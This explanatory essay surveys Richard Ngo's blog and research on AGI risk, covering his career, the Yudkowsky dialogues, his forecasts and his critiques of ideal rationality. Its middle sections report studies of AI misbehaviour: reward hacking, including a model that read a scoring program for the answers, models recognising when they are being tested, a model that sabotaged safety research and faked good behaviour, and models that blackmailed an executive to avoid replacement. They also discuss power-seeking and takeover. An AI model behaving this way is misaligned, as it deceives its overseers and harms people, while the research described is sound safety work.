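# Thinking Complete: Richard Ngo's blog on AGI, alignment and agency

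## What is Thinking Complete, and how did it develop?

Thinking Complete is the personal blog of Richard Ngo, an AI researcher and writer who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI and has been independent since November 2024. Ngo started it on Blogspot as a student and wrote there about philosophy, politics, books, machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. Later essays appear in his Substack newsletter, Mind the Future.

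Much of the writing concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do most of the cognitive tasks humans can do. Definitions vary. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a running collection of brief posts, Ngo describes a system that can reliably stand in for typical white-collar workers as meeting one of the weaker definitions. In 2026 Ngo told Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, that predicting the date of AGI is like someone in 1500 predicting the date of the industrial revolution without knowing what an industrial revolution is. Another recurring topic is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend.

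Ngo wrote as a member of two overlapping communities. One is effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (Chappell, 2023) likens this to seeking the best return on an investment of moral effort. The movement was an early source of money and people for AI safety. The other community gathers on LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI that grew out of the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic theorist of AI risk. The Alignment Forum is a linked site for technical alignment research. Ngo was reading LessWrong in high school, and later posted many of the blog's essays there, on the Alignment Forum or on the EA Forum, depending on the subject. For example, Ngo posted *Scope-sensitive ethics* (Ngo, 2021), which tried to keep the central intuition of utilitarianism without its demand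 for a single scale of value, on the EA Forum.

### The Blogspot years

The blog's *Archive* page lists "Hello world" as the first post, and Ngo was publishing full essays by November 2017. Some early entries read more like notes. In *Topics on my mind* (2018), Ngo describes a thesis on how machine learning models should represent words. The usual method turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, so that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives "queen". Ngo liked how well this suited words that come in degrees, such as drizzle, shower and downpour, and thought the study of language was leading to the question of what a concept is, and even what intelligence is.

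AI safety is one of the archive's eleven subject headings, which range from the philosophy of science to "Modern life and the future of society". Five of the eleven entries under politics and economics are reviews of *Why Nations Fail*, *The Technology Trap*, *23 Things They Don't Tell You About Capitalism*, Tyler Cowen's *The Complacent Class* and Germaine Greer's *The Female Eunuch*. The other six include a defence of a new version of liquid democracy. Elsewhere, the archive includes a comparison of Oxford with Cambridge and a list of 25 favourite poems.

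Ngo explained where this range came from in *My intellectual influences*, published in November 2020. The first strong influence was Yudkowsky. By then Ngo still accepted many of Yudkowsky's core claims but had lost interest in "rationality" as a grand idea, preferring particular habits of good thinking and communities with good standards of argument. Ngo calls two other bodies of work foundational: the blogger Scott Alexander's essays on political tribalism, and the economist Robin Hanson's work on signalling, the theory that people do many things to show others what they are like.

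A second group of books changed Ngo's mind about history. Ngo had once believed that technology and economics largely determine its course, partly because people so often make the same discovery independently. Histories of computing and industrial research weakened that belief by showing how particular people had built technologies that now seem inevitable. Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* and the essays of the investors Peter Thiel and Paul Graham then persuaded Ngo that people alive now could have a comparable influence. Ngo describes the resulting outlook as close to Silicon Valley's, but with ideas in place of technologies, and warned that some of this account might be hindsight.

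In *Epistemic modesty* (2017), Ngo asks how much the mere fact of disagreement should change a person's beliefs, a question that faces anyone who hopes to change the world with unusual ideas. Suppose two equally intelligent, rational and well-informed people start from the same assumptions, but one gives a claim a probability of 80% and the other 20%, and they have no time to discuss it. At least one of them is missing something, and they can't tell which, so both should move to 50%. Ngo calls this the symmetry argument.

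Ngo suggests treating each opinion you encounter as a sample from everyone who has a view on the matter. The samples come from a social bubble, but statistics can in principle correct for that. If opinions are samples, one more dissenter should shift a belief only slightly, even if the dissenter is your equal and agrees with you about what everyone else thinks. The symmetry between the two of you, however, implies that you should move halfway toward the dissenter's view. If one equal could lower any belief to 50% in this way, the opinions of billions would have to be overwhelming, and no rational person could ever defy a consensus.

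Ngo traces the trouble to a regress. Call a person's way of reasoning R. R might have a systematic flaw, so the person adopts R′, which is the same but a little less confident. R′ might have a flaw too, which leads to R″, and so on until very little confidence is left. Ngo considers three ways out:

- The corrections might be bounded. If the first took ten percentage points off a belief, the next five, and each later one half as much as the one before, the total loss would never exceed twenty. Ngo rejects this, because symmetry requires that a correction be able to bring any belief down to about 50%.
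- The reasoner might be certain of having taken everything into account already. This is the ideal Bayesian, who gives every claim a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. But such a reasoner can give no probability at all to Bayesian reasoning being wrong, and so could not properly weigh a published proof that it was inconsistent.
- A system of reasoning might be able to assign a sensible, small probability to its own systematic error. Ngo saw a likeness to Gödel's result that a proof system of this kind cannot demonstrate its own consistency, and left open whether probabilities allow an escape.

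The regress seems weaker than Ngo presents it. It requires a new reason for doubt at every round, but the doubt about R′ may be largely the doubt about R, counted twice. That objection doesn't affect the clash between sampling and symmetry. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) had covered much of the same ground a few days earlier, as Ngo acknowledged, but Lewis was far more comfortable with the conclusion. Lewis holds that in most cases people should pay almost no attention to the view they find most persuasive and should follow an idealised consensus of experts. Ngo took slavish agreement with other people as a sign that the reasoning had gone wrong. Ngo returned to the complaint about the ideal Bayesian in later essays on rationality.

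### DeepMind, OpenAI and teaching

Ngo grew up between New Zealand and Vietnam, studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford, and took a master's degree in machine learning at Cambridge. Ngo's career then alternated between computer science and philosophy. At DeepMind in London, Ngo worked as a research engineer with Jan Leike on early forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It later became a standard part of making chatbots, but at the time the systems were mostly simulated robots hopping or finding their way through mazes. Ngo said on Manifold that, in retrospect, it was striking how little work DeepMind did on language. Its leaders believed that intelligence needed experience of acting in an environment.

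Ngo also found that people in the field were more confused than expected about what AGI meant and what the arguments for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) rested on. Ngo left DeepMind without another job lined up and spent a year at Cambridge on a doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning, a field that barely existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then messaged Ngo on Facebook because he wanted an in-house futurist. Ngo took up this unusual role on the company's governance team in 2021, forecasting what advanced AI would be able to do and what dangers it would bring. Ngo and Altman met fairly regularly. Ngo recalls having a great deal of intellectual freedom at OpenAI, and colleagues who were odder than the aspiring professors at DeepMind and took AGI more seriously.

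*Three intuitions about effective altruism* (2022), from this period, shows the blog at its most ambitious. Ngo's first intuition is that the world has no "adults in the room". Before covid, Ngo had hoped that serious people would step forward in a global crisis, but none did. Even New Zealand, which protected its own population very well, did nothing to speed up vaccines for everyone else, such as allowing trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Existing institutions do solve large problems, but they take decades to notice, decide and act. Ngo thought EA could move talent, money and ideas faster than almost any other group. Ngo half admitted that the pandemic was awkward evidence for this, because EA had warned of pandemics early and reached accurate beliefs quickly but still made little difference to the outcome.

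Ngo then argues against a habit of EA thought, the search for the project that does the most good per unit of resources. With finite resources, that is formally the same as asking how to do the most good overall. In practice, Ngo says, the first question leads people to evaluate the projects they already have, when the hard part is finding any way to change the world at all. A scientist who notices an anomaly cannot tell in advance whether understanding it will do good or harm. One who insists on settling that first may never investigate, while a curious one may discover something nobody else knows and can then work out what to do with it. Ngo also saw a drawback in scale, since EA was quick partly because it was small and its members trusted one another. A larger gap in the argument is that finding a way to change the world does not show anyone how to use it well, and curiosity does not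 prevent them from using it badly.

In the last of the three intuitions, Ngo expected EA to depend more and more on creating talent rather than recruiting it. The model was the culture of entrepreneurs, who tell newcomers that anyone can succeed by trying hard enough, although Ngo noted that entrepreneurs learn of their mistakes much sooner than people trying to improve the long-term future. In the EA Forum version, *Three intuitions about EA*, Ngo (2022) also suggested turning some local reading groups into working groups.

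Ngo had a direct stake in this because he created the curriculum for AGI Safety Fundamentals, one of the two training programmes that the essay holds up as examples. The curriculum is also called Alignment Fundamentals, and a short biography from the Foresight Institute, *Richard Ngo*, describes it as widely used for introducing the core ideas of AI safety and governance. Ngo had done some similar teaching on the blog, on a smaller scale. Its *Archive* includes an introduction to deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), an essay on why deep learning works, another on reasons to be sceptical of it, and summaries of research papers.

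### Resignation and Mind the Future

Ngo resigned from OpenAI in November 2024. His manager, Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser on AGI readiness, had left three weeks earlier, as Meyer (2024) reported in late October in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* lists more than a dozen others who had left, including Leike, who had co-led the company's main alignment team. Leike said when he left that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

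In a farewell message to colleagues, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, Ngo wrote that there was "no single main driver" for leaving, but that "unanswered questions about the events of the last twelve months" had made it harder to trust that work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long run. Those months had begun with the board abruptly firing Altman for a lack of candour and Altman's return soon afterwards. They also included a scandal over agreements that stopped former employees from criticising the company. Ngo recalled on Manifold that some staff called such terms fairly normal for a hedge fund, while others answered that OpenAI was not trying to be one. Ngo thinks people who expect to gain extraordinary power should meet correspondingly high standards.

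The message also divided OpenAI's mission of making AGI go well into two parts. The "making AGI" part seemed to Ngo to be on track, but the "go well" part had turned out much harder to contribute to "in a robustly positive way", especially where existential risk was concerned. Many actions aren't robustly positive because they help if one account of the danger is correct and do harm if another is. Ngo gave an example on the podcast, in a different context. People who fear that terrorists will use AI to build biological weapons have reason to concentrate power over the technology, but doing so would make it easier for an AI system to seize control.

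This is the gap in the 2022 essay, seen from inside a company with a great deal of influence. Ngo has since agreed, in a comment on the EA Forum, that much of the difficulty in AI safety lies in avoiding net harm, and has disengaged from EA after more than a decade. The farewell message was still diplomatic. According to Transformer, Ngo wrote of having "really enjoyed" the job, and it would be a mistake to read the resignation as a verdict on OpenAI alone. Ngo warned in the same message that the scale of what AGI might bring feeds "biases, rationalizations, and tribalism", which is a danger for the company's critics too.

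Ngo planned to do "mostly-independent" research and has kept to it. His newsletter, Mind the Future, dates from this later phase and covers a narrower range of topics than the Blogspot site. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists it as a free, infrequent publication with the tagline "Where the world is going" and eleven issues at the time of the listing. The recent titles listed there are about power, political movements and the health of societies, and one announces a curriculum on modern politics. Ngo has also published a book of short stories.

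On Manifold, Ngo explained the choice to work alone by comparison with tenured professors, who could in theory study anything but mostly continue their earlier work. Ngo wants enough distance from that pressure to think "unpublishable thoughts" until they lead to publishable ones. This is a more practical version of the 2017 question about defying a consensus, and Ngo's answer no longer depends on being the better reasoner. Ngo said that many researchers have far stronger backgrounds in machine learning theory or economics, but that an independent writer is free to spend years on ideas those researchers would have to drop.

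## Why did Ngo think advanced AI could escape human control, and how have the predictions fared?

The confusion that Ngo had noticed at DeepMind became the subject of *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), which Ngo wrote after a conference on beneficial AGI. The people there agreed that AI safety mattered but gave very different reasons. Ngo had taken these for facets of one idea, and now counted at least six arguments, any of which a person could accept while rejecting the rest:

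- Maximisers are dangerous. A superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, will act as if it were maximising some numerical measure of value. Nobody can write down a measure that captures human values, and a system that pushes hard on any other will seize control. This was the original case, made by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.
- Nobody knows how to load a target. Even people who knew exactly what they wanted could not build a system that tries to do it. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, and humans ended up wanting other things.
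- Ordinary AI may outcompete us. Systems built without any great breakthrough come to run the economy, competition punishes anyone who slows down, and the systems' decisions grow too complex for people to correct. Ngo took this argument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.
- Humans aren't safe either. No person or known institution would keep acceptable values through an astronomically long period of absolute power, so an AI system that faithfully carries out someone's values is not enough.
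- People may misuse AI or make mistakes with it. A perfectly obedient system could still invent terrible weapons, entrench a dictatorship or run a planet-sized project with a bug in it.
- The impact will be large. AGI will change the world so much that learning how to steer it is probably worthwhile, even if the details are unclear.

Several arguments for one conclusion normally strengthen it. But if a field keeps its conclusion while its reasons change, its members may be defending something they already wanted to believe, and Ngo counted this as weak evidence against the arguments. He also gave a counterexample from the researcher Beth Barnes. Someone who worried about nuclear weapons before they existed would have been right to worry, even though their reasons could have been just as mixed, including deliberate use, accidents, a runaway chain reaction and political instability.

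The mixing also matters in practice, because work on one problem may do nothing for another. For example, a method that made AI perfectly obedient would solve target loading but would not prevent misuse. Ngo asked researchers to state which problem they were working on and what they were assuming. Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a similar complaint in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview for the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He supported the field's growth but wanted much better analysis before urging people to leave other good work for it.

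### The second species argument

Ngo attempted that analysis himself in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a report of about 15,000 words that takes no earlier claim for granted. The report argues that humans control the world because of their intelligence, and that if they build something more intelligent that doesn't want to obey them, they may become the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo splits this argument into four premises and claims there is a significant chance that all four will come true without a concerted effort to prevent it.

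Ngo's first premise is that people will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans, meaning better at a wide range of tasks. A developer can train a system on each task separately, or can train general skills that let it pick up new tasks quickly, as humans do. Ngo thought jobs like running a company would need general skills, because there is too little data to train on them directly. Once a system reached human level, people could copy it, and the copies could learn from one another and help design their successors. One doubt is that a thousand copies share the same blind spots, and so may be much less useful than a thousand experts. That would slow further progress but not limit how far it could go.

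The next premise is that these systems will be agents that pursue large-scale goals. Ngo didn't think intelligence guaranteed this, and *AGI safety from first principles* breaks agency into six traits, each a matter of degree:

- self-awareness, or understanding that it is part of the world and affects it
- planning over long sequences of actions
- consequentialism, which here means choosing plans by their outcomes
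- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future
- coherence, or working as a unit towards a single plan
- flexibility when circumstances change

A calculator has none of these traits, while a GPS navigator is slightly consequentialist because it reroutes drivers around traffic. Ngo suspected that such traits appear only if training selects for them. The human visual system does impressive processing without having goals, and a language model might likewise learn to answer questions that no human can, while having none of the six traits. Understanding the world and changing it seem inseparable to us, perhaps only because our ancestors needed to do both.

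Against this, Ngo noted that rich and competitive training environments reward long-range strategy, and that companies will prefer agents because they are more useful. An AI's goals may also grow beyond the small tasks it was trained on, just as some people now hope to influence the next thousand years, although evolution never selected anyone for that. The prediction about companies has held up very well. Developers took language models that mostly answered questions and trained them as agents.

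Ngo thought the goals could be bad because people often can't recognise good behaviour, human values are complicated, and it is hard to find training examples that separate the intended goal from others that fit equally well. Seeking influence may also earn rewards during training. Ngo therefore urged researchers to think of a reward as a tool for shaping a system's motives, not as a description of what the system will want. A sceptic could reply that if training on many tasks gives a system many values, we will probably like some of them, and the single-minded maximiser of the older arguments never appears. I think that is right about the maximiser, but Ngo's premise requires only a serious conflict between the system's goals and ours, which can arise even if the system has mixed motives.

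The last premise is that such systems would gain control of humanity's future. Ngo thought this depended on how fast AI improves, how well people can see what their systems are doing, how tightly they restrict those systems, and how well companies and governments coordinate. In *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, Ngo accepted that the report should say why early work could make a lasting difference. A reviewer replied that this is much harder to show for a gradual transition, because if many generations of AI slowly take over the economy, changing the goals of the earliest ones may have no predictable effect on the outcome. This objection weakens the case for early work without disputing the danger.

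Ngo's shorter technical posts from this period are about how training shapes an AI system's goals. The series *Shaping safer goals* looks at AI systems that learn in groups, and at how changes to their environment might make them less inclined to seek power. *Arguments against myopic training* criticises a proposal to reward a system only for its supervisor's approval of its next action, so that it has no reason to plan ahead. Ngo objected that a supervisor who wants useful behaviour must approve actions for their long-term effects, which gives the system a reason to plan ahead after all. Researchers often divide the problem into outer alignment (rewarding the right thing) and inner alignment (getting the system to want it). Ngo found this division unhelpful because no reward fully specifies what a system should want. *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* (2021) argues that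 a highly intelligent system could in principle have almost any goal, but that we can infer little from this about which goals training will produce.

### The dialogues with Yudkowsky

Ngo's long-term plan was to build AI systems better than humans at safety research and have them help align their successors. In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued on Discord about whether any plan like this could work. Nate Soares, who ran Yudkowsky's research institute, moderated.

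Yudkowsky expected that, at best, a few developers would have between three months and two years before others could build an AGI that destroys the world. Someone would have to use an early AGI for a "pivotal act" that prevents this. His stock example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt all GPUs, the chips that run AI. He used it to show how much power the act would require, not as an actual plan. A system that powerful must search a vast space of possible actions for the few that lead to a specific outcome, and Yudkowsky held that a strong enough search is dangerous whatever its purpose. The ability would carry over to other goals, just as a system trained to drive red cars very well could also drive blue ones.

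Ngo replied that humans may connect intelligence with power-seeking for reasons peculiar to human evolution. Our ancestors had to survive in a harsh world and compete with one another, which a network trained on mathematics does not have to do. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could already do some reasoning with very little agency. So AI might surpass humans at research, he argued, well before it was any good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky accepted that this might work for proving theorems, but said no theorem would save the world. He thought science was different because scientists have to model the real world and plan experiments in it.

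Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to the root of their disagreement when Ngo described a system that writes plans for hypothetical situations but never acts on them. Yudkowsky answered that it becomes a dangerous agent if someone gives it the real situation as its hypothetical, because the danger lies in the plan. Soares later compared an effective plan to a laser that must hit a distant target through fog and mirrors. The plan has to correct for anything that would throw it off course, including a human trying to switch the system off. Ngo agreed with much of this for extremely capable systems, but thought the earliest superhuman ones might spend 99% of their effort on the problem they were given and 1% on manipulating people. Yudkowsky said the 1% would be lethal in a system that designs nanomachines.

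Yudkowsky's argument is strong for a plan that must overcome every obstacle with nobody checking it, but much weaker for research that people can test in stages. Its strength therefore depends heavily on whether the world needs a pivotal act at all, a question he and Ngo mostly set aside as geopolitics.

In the next session, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed Ngo's criticism that Yudkowsky trusted one clean abstraction too much, and had done so before. In 2008 Yudkowsky had argued with Robin Hanson about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly makes itself smarter. Deep learning then produced powerful systems mainly by using far more computing power. Yudkowsky replied that his argument about recursive self-improvement was still correct, but that something else had happened first. Ngo answered that a prediction of doom needs the extra premise that nothing else will happen first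 this time. Yudkowsky agreed that people should state such premises explicitly.

Yudkowsky also said repeatedly that his idea was hard to convey without exercises that nobody had yet devised. Scott Alexander's *Practically a Book Review* compares Yudkowsky's frustration to that of arguing with an inventor who adds a few more pulleys each time someone refutes his perpetual motion machine. The comparison slightly overstates the strength of Yudkowsky's position, because physicists can state and test the law that rules out perpetual motion, whereas Ngo was still asking what Yudkowsky's principle predicted.

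*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* then set out a positive case. Programs had mastered chess, Go and protein folding with far less generality than people expected, and Ngo thought this would continue with theorem-proving, programming and many office jobs. Ngo saw a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to understanding the world, but admitted having been closer to Yudkowsky's view before the GPT models. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar, so Ngo attributed most of humans' leap ahead of chimpanzees, an apparent counterexample, to culture, which rewards individuals for learning what others know. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so Ngo thought they would not make a similar leap.

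Carl Shulman, another participant, said sudden gains could also come from making fewer mistakes per step. If a system's accuracy on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, its chance of completing a hundred-step task rises from about 37% to about 90%.

In a comment on Ngo's document, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI system might well prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ended. A proof made with AI followed in November 2026. This fits Ngo's forecast about mathematics but doesn't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky had put nanotechnology in a different class.

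Ngo's main concession was about governments. After comparing possible safety measures with the effort each would take, Ngo decided that the optimism at the start of the debate had been unjustified and concluded that "AI risk is higher than I previously believed". But Ngo found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism less convincing than expected.

### From reward hacking to power-seeking

Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann made the argument more concrete in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They assume that developers will train AGI roughly as they train chatbots, first on huge amounts of data and then by rewarding good behaviour, and describe how this could go wrong in three steps.

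Ngo's argument begins with reward hacking, or earning rewards in ways the designers didn't intend. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being trained, tested or used. A model with this knowledge could work out which tricks its supervisors would miss and use only those.

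There is now good evidence for this step. In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had been asked to write faster code but instead searched the scoring program for the answer and returned that. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use far better than chance, though not quite as well as people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that both behaviours had become more common.

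In the second step, the model acquires broad goals that carry over to new situations. Those goals will be misaligned if rewards consistently favour the wrong thing, or if the model learns to care about the feedback itself. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested something close to this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage safety research and fake good behaviour, though nobody had trained it to do either. Most of this wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. Bad behaviour can therefore spread from one setting to another, but the model may have learned a general idea of being a bad actor rather than a stable long-term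 goal.

The third step is power-seeking. Money, influence and survival help with almost any broad goal, so a model with such a goal may behave well until it can safely stop. The evidence for this step is weaker. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put models from several developers in a fictional company that planned to replace them, and many of the models blackmailed an executive to prevent it. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and choosing an obvious one in a fictional scenario does not show that a model would pursue power patiently across many situations.

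### t-AGI and the forecasts for 2025

Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) replaces the question of when AGI will appear with a sliding scale. Ngo calls a system a t-AGI if it outperforms most experts at most kinds of cognitive work when each expert has time t per task. A one-second AGI recognises objects and answers trivia questions. A one-minute AGI answers questions about a short text or video and looks up facts. A one-day AGI writes insightful essays, develops new apps and reviews scientific papers, and a one-month AGI founds a startup or makes new scientific discoveries. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

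The scale is based on the idea that staying coherent over time is hard. Long tasks take a model further from its training data, and training on them takes more computing power and time. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, objected that what a person does during a month-long task matters more than its length. He thought AI might soon find it easy to summarise an enormous book, but that language models would never be able to invent a new kind of laser sensor, because the inventor has to build a web of new concepts from scratch. Ngo agreed that AI would not become capable of all one-month tasks at the same time, but expected the gaps to be smaller than people would otherwise guess.

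Ngo also gave each of the following a chance of more than 50% by the end of 2025:

- Human-level situational awareness. Roughly right, given how well models recognised tests.
- Better multi-step plans than any human across a wide range of fields, such as the businesses that hire McKinsey. Unproven, since nobody ran a comparison on that scale.
- Better reviews than most peer reviewers write. Unsettled, because there is no agreed measure of a good review.
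- Designing, coding and distributing whole apps. Right for simple apps, although people usually still handled the accounts needed to publish them.
- Beating any human at any computer task that takes an office worker ten minutes. Wrong. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, the best agents had only about drawn level with the human score.
- Award-winning short stories and publishable books. Half right at most. A largely AI-written story won a second prize in a Chinese science fiction contest in 2023, but a person had guided and cut it.
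- Coherent five-minute films. Wrong if the model has to make the whole film, since the leading video models produced clips of well under a minute that people then joined together.
- Passing the tests of autonomous replication used on GPT-4. Probably right. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that models could do many of the component tasks, such as renting cloud computers, but struggled with identity checks.
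- Romantic or sexual chats with AI for 5% of American adults, and strong attachment for 1%. Probably right. In a 2025 survey by Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute, 19% said they had chatted with a simulated romantic partner.
- Cooperation between AI systems without special training. Probably right. In the AI Village, a public experiment in 2025, four models with a shared chat raised about $2,000 for charity, with some help from spectators.

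That makes five right or probably right, two wrong and three unclear, which is reasonable for forecasts at just over 50%. However, the deadline gave the forecasts 2.75 years, while Ngo's private estimates were mostly closer to two, and several of the forecasts would have failed on the earlier date. Ngo also expected the best humans to remain better at writing novels, sticking to a plan for several days, making scientific breakthroughs and doing manual work. All four predictions held at the end of 2025, eleven months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

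METR's time horizon is the closest thing to a measurement of t. It is how long human experts take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR estimated it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and at more than ten hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That does not make these models five-hour or ten-hour AGIs, because METR's tasks are mostly software and a 50% success rate is a lower bar than beating most experts at most kinds of thinking.

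The growth rates are easier to compare. In the comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, or double about every five and a half months. In March 2025 METR found a doubling time of about seven months over the previous six years, and a faster pace since 2024. Ngo's guess about the rate was good, but the forecast Ngo drew from it, that coherence over several days was six or seven years away, looks too slow for software.

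The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had told Ngo in the same comments that growth would speed up, because AI systems that could handle half-hour tasks would start to automate AI research. Kokotajlo expected AI to do everything on Ngo's list of remaining human strengths by the end of 2027, except possibly manual work. He warned that the two forecasts would be hard to tell apart until it was nearly too late to act on the difference.

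## Why does Ngo reject the ideal of the perfectly rational agent, and what would replace it?

Yudkowsky's case in the 2021 dialogues depended on a view of what a very capable mind has to be like. The exact version of that view is the expected utility maximiser, an idealised agent that gives each outcome a probability and a utility, which is a number for its value. For each action, the agent multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Offered a certain utility of 4 or a 50% chance of 10, it gambles, because the gamble is worth 5 on average.

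John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's choices fit this description if its preferences obey four axioms. Under these axioms, the agent can compare any two options (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). Its preferences don't jump when probabilities change slightly (continuity). And if it prefers A to B, it still prefers A when someone mixes the same chance of C into both (independence).

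Breaking the axioms can cost money. Someone who prefers San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose and San Francisco to Berkeley may pay $50 for each move and end up back in San Francisco, $150 poorer. Many writers on AI risk have inferred from such "money pumps" that a sufficiently capable AI will look like an expected utility maximiser. *There are no coherence theorems*, a critical essay on the EA Forum, quotes one version of the warning, which is that if you don't maximise expected utility, you risk "being predictably parted from your money for nothing".

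Strong Bayesianism is the companion ideal for beliefs. It holds that any other method of reasoning works only to the extent that it approximates the ideal Bayesian of Ngo's 2017 essay. The usual model is Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the evidence and gives shorter programs more weight. AIXI, an imaginary agent from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, combines the two ideals by predicting with Solomonoff induction and picking the actions with the highest expected reward. It would need infinite computing power, so its defenders offer it as a standard rather than a design.

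### Four essays against the ideal

Ngo began in September 2018 by naming the view he opposes "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki article on the dispute that followed, notes that people disagree even about what the disagreement is. Ngo contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can write an equation for momentum and prove things about it. Biologists can't do without the concept of fitness, but they can't write an equation that derives an animal's fitness from simpler traits, because it depends on practically everything about the animal and its surroundings. Realists expect intelligence to be like momentum, while Ngo expects it to be more like fitness, since brains and neural networks are both messy.

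One defender of theoretical research accepted the comparison with fitness but argued that biologists gained a great deal from the theory of evolution, so a comparable theory of rational agents would be well worth having. Another researcher answered that people can build long chains of reasoning only on concepts that give precise predictions, which a rough idea of fitness doesn't. The exchange doesn't undermine Ngo's comparison, but it weakens the scepticism about research that Ngo drew from it. In 2020 Ngo framed the issue better by asking how much we can learn about the AGIs people are worried about from the limiting case of unlimited intelligence.

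*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) challenges the money-pump argument. The axioms concern the choices an agent would make at a single moment, but real behaviour unfolds over time, so applying them requires deciding what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is a whole history of the world, no behaviour is incoherent, because the traveller may like going round in circles. If an outcome is the state of the world at one instant, the theory excludes ordinary goals. An author might want at least one person to read a book every year for a thousand years, and no snapshot of the world could show whether that had happened. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is also older and remembers the trip, so the world is not in the same state as before. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions but kept the broad conclusion.

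The best reply is in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, where Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, responds to Ngo and others. Grace argues that the losses from incoherence give an agent a reason to reform its own preferences, give designers a reason to build more coherent agents, and give coherent agents an edge over their competitors. This argument doesn't need to define coherent behaviour from the outside. It seems right for an agent that really is losing money through circular trades, but AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* acknowledges that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. Ngo answered that nobody had yet explained what it means for a real-world agent to be a coherent maximiser, if behaviour alone can't show it.

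In *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), Ngo turns from choices to beliefs. The philosopher Ned Block imagined Blockhead, a machine consisting only of an enormous lookup table. If the table listed the best action for every possible sequence of inputs over the next million years, Blockhead would behave exactly like a superintelligence, but nobody would learn how intelligence works by studying it, because it does no thinking. Ngo thinks the ideal Bayesian is misleading in the same way. It simulates every possible universe and checks each against the evidence, which is different from reasoning even if the two agree in the limit.

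The essay also has a dialogue in which Alice tries to follow Bob's advice to be more like an ideal Bayesian. She asks whether she should consider every sceptical hypothesis, including evil demons, and whether she should stop testing her theories with predictions, since an ideal reasoner gains nothing by stating them in advance. Bob keeps telling her to use common sense, and Ngo's point is that Bob's advice relies mostly on that common sense.

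A commenter defended the ideal by comparing it to the Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine that is as efficient as the laws of physics allow. Writing its equations on a car won't improve the car, the commenter argued, but they are still worth knowing. Similarly, someone who understands Solomonoff induction can get useful rules of thumb from it, such as a preference for simple hypotheses. That is a fair point, but engineers can also use the Carnot engine to calculate how far a real engine falls short of the ideal. An engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin, for example, can turn at most half its heat into work. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a person's reasoning about, say, superintelligence.

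By *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024) Ngo had a more precise target. Ngo breaks Bayesianism into five claims about ideal reasoning:

- It deals in propositions that are either true or false.
- It gives each proposition a probability.
- The probabilities are personal degrees of belief.
- At any one time they obey the axioms of probability.
- They change only by Bayes' rule.

The rivals Ngo lists each give up one of the last four. Ngo gives up the first, because many claims are only roughly true. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and every point on a sphere's surface is exactly the same distance from its centre. Together, these claims imply that the Earth has no mountains. Ngo would instead judge the spherical model as a whole, as better than a flat Earth but useless for deciding where to ski. Most of science is building such models, whereas Bayes' rule only helps people choose among the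 ones they already have. One bit of evidence rules out half the possibilities. Ngo argues that if everyone with a doctorate in fundamental physics had contributed one usable bit towards unifying general relativity and quantum mechanics, they would have finished many times over.

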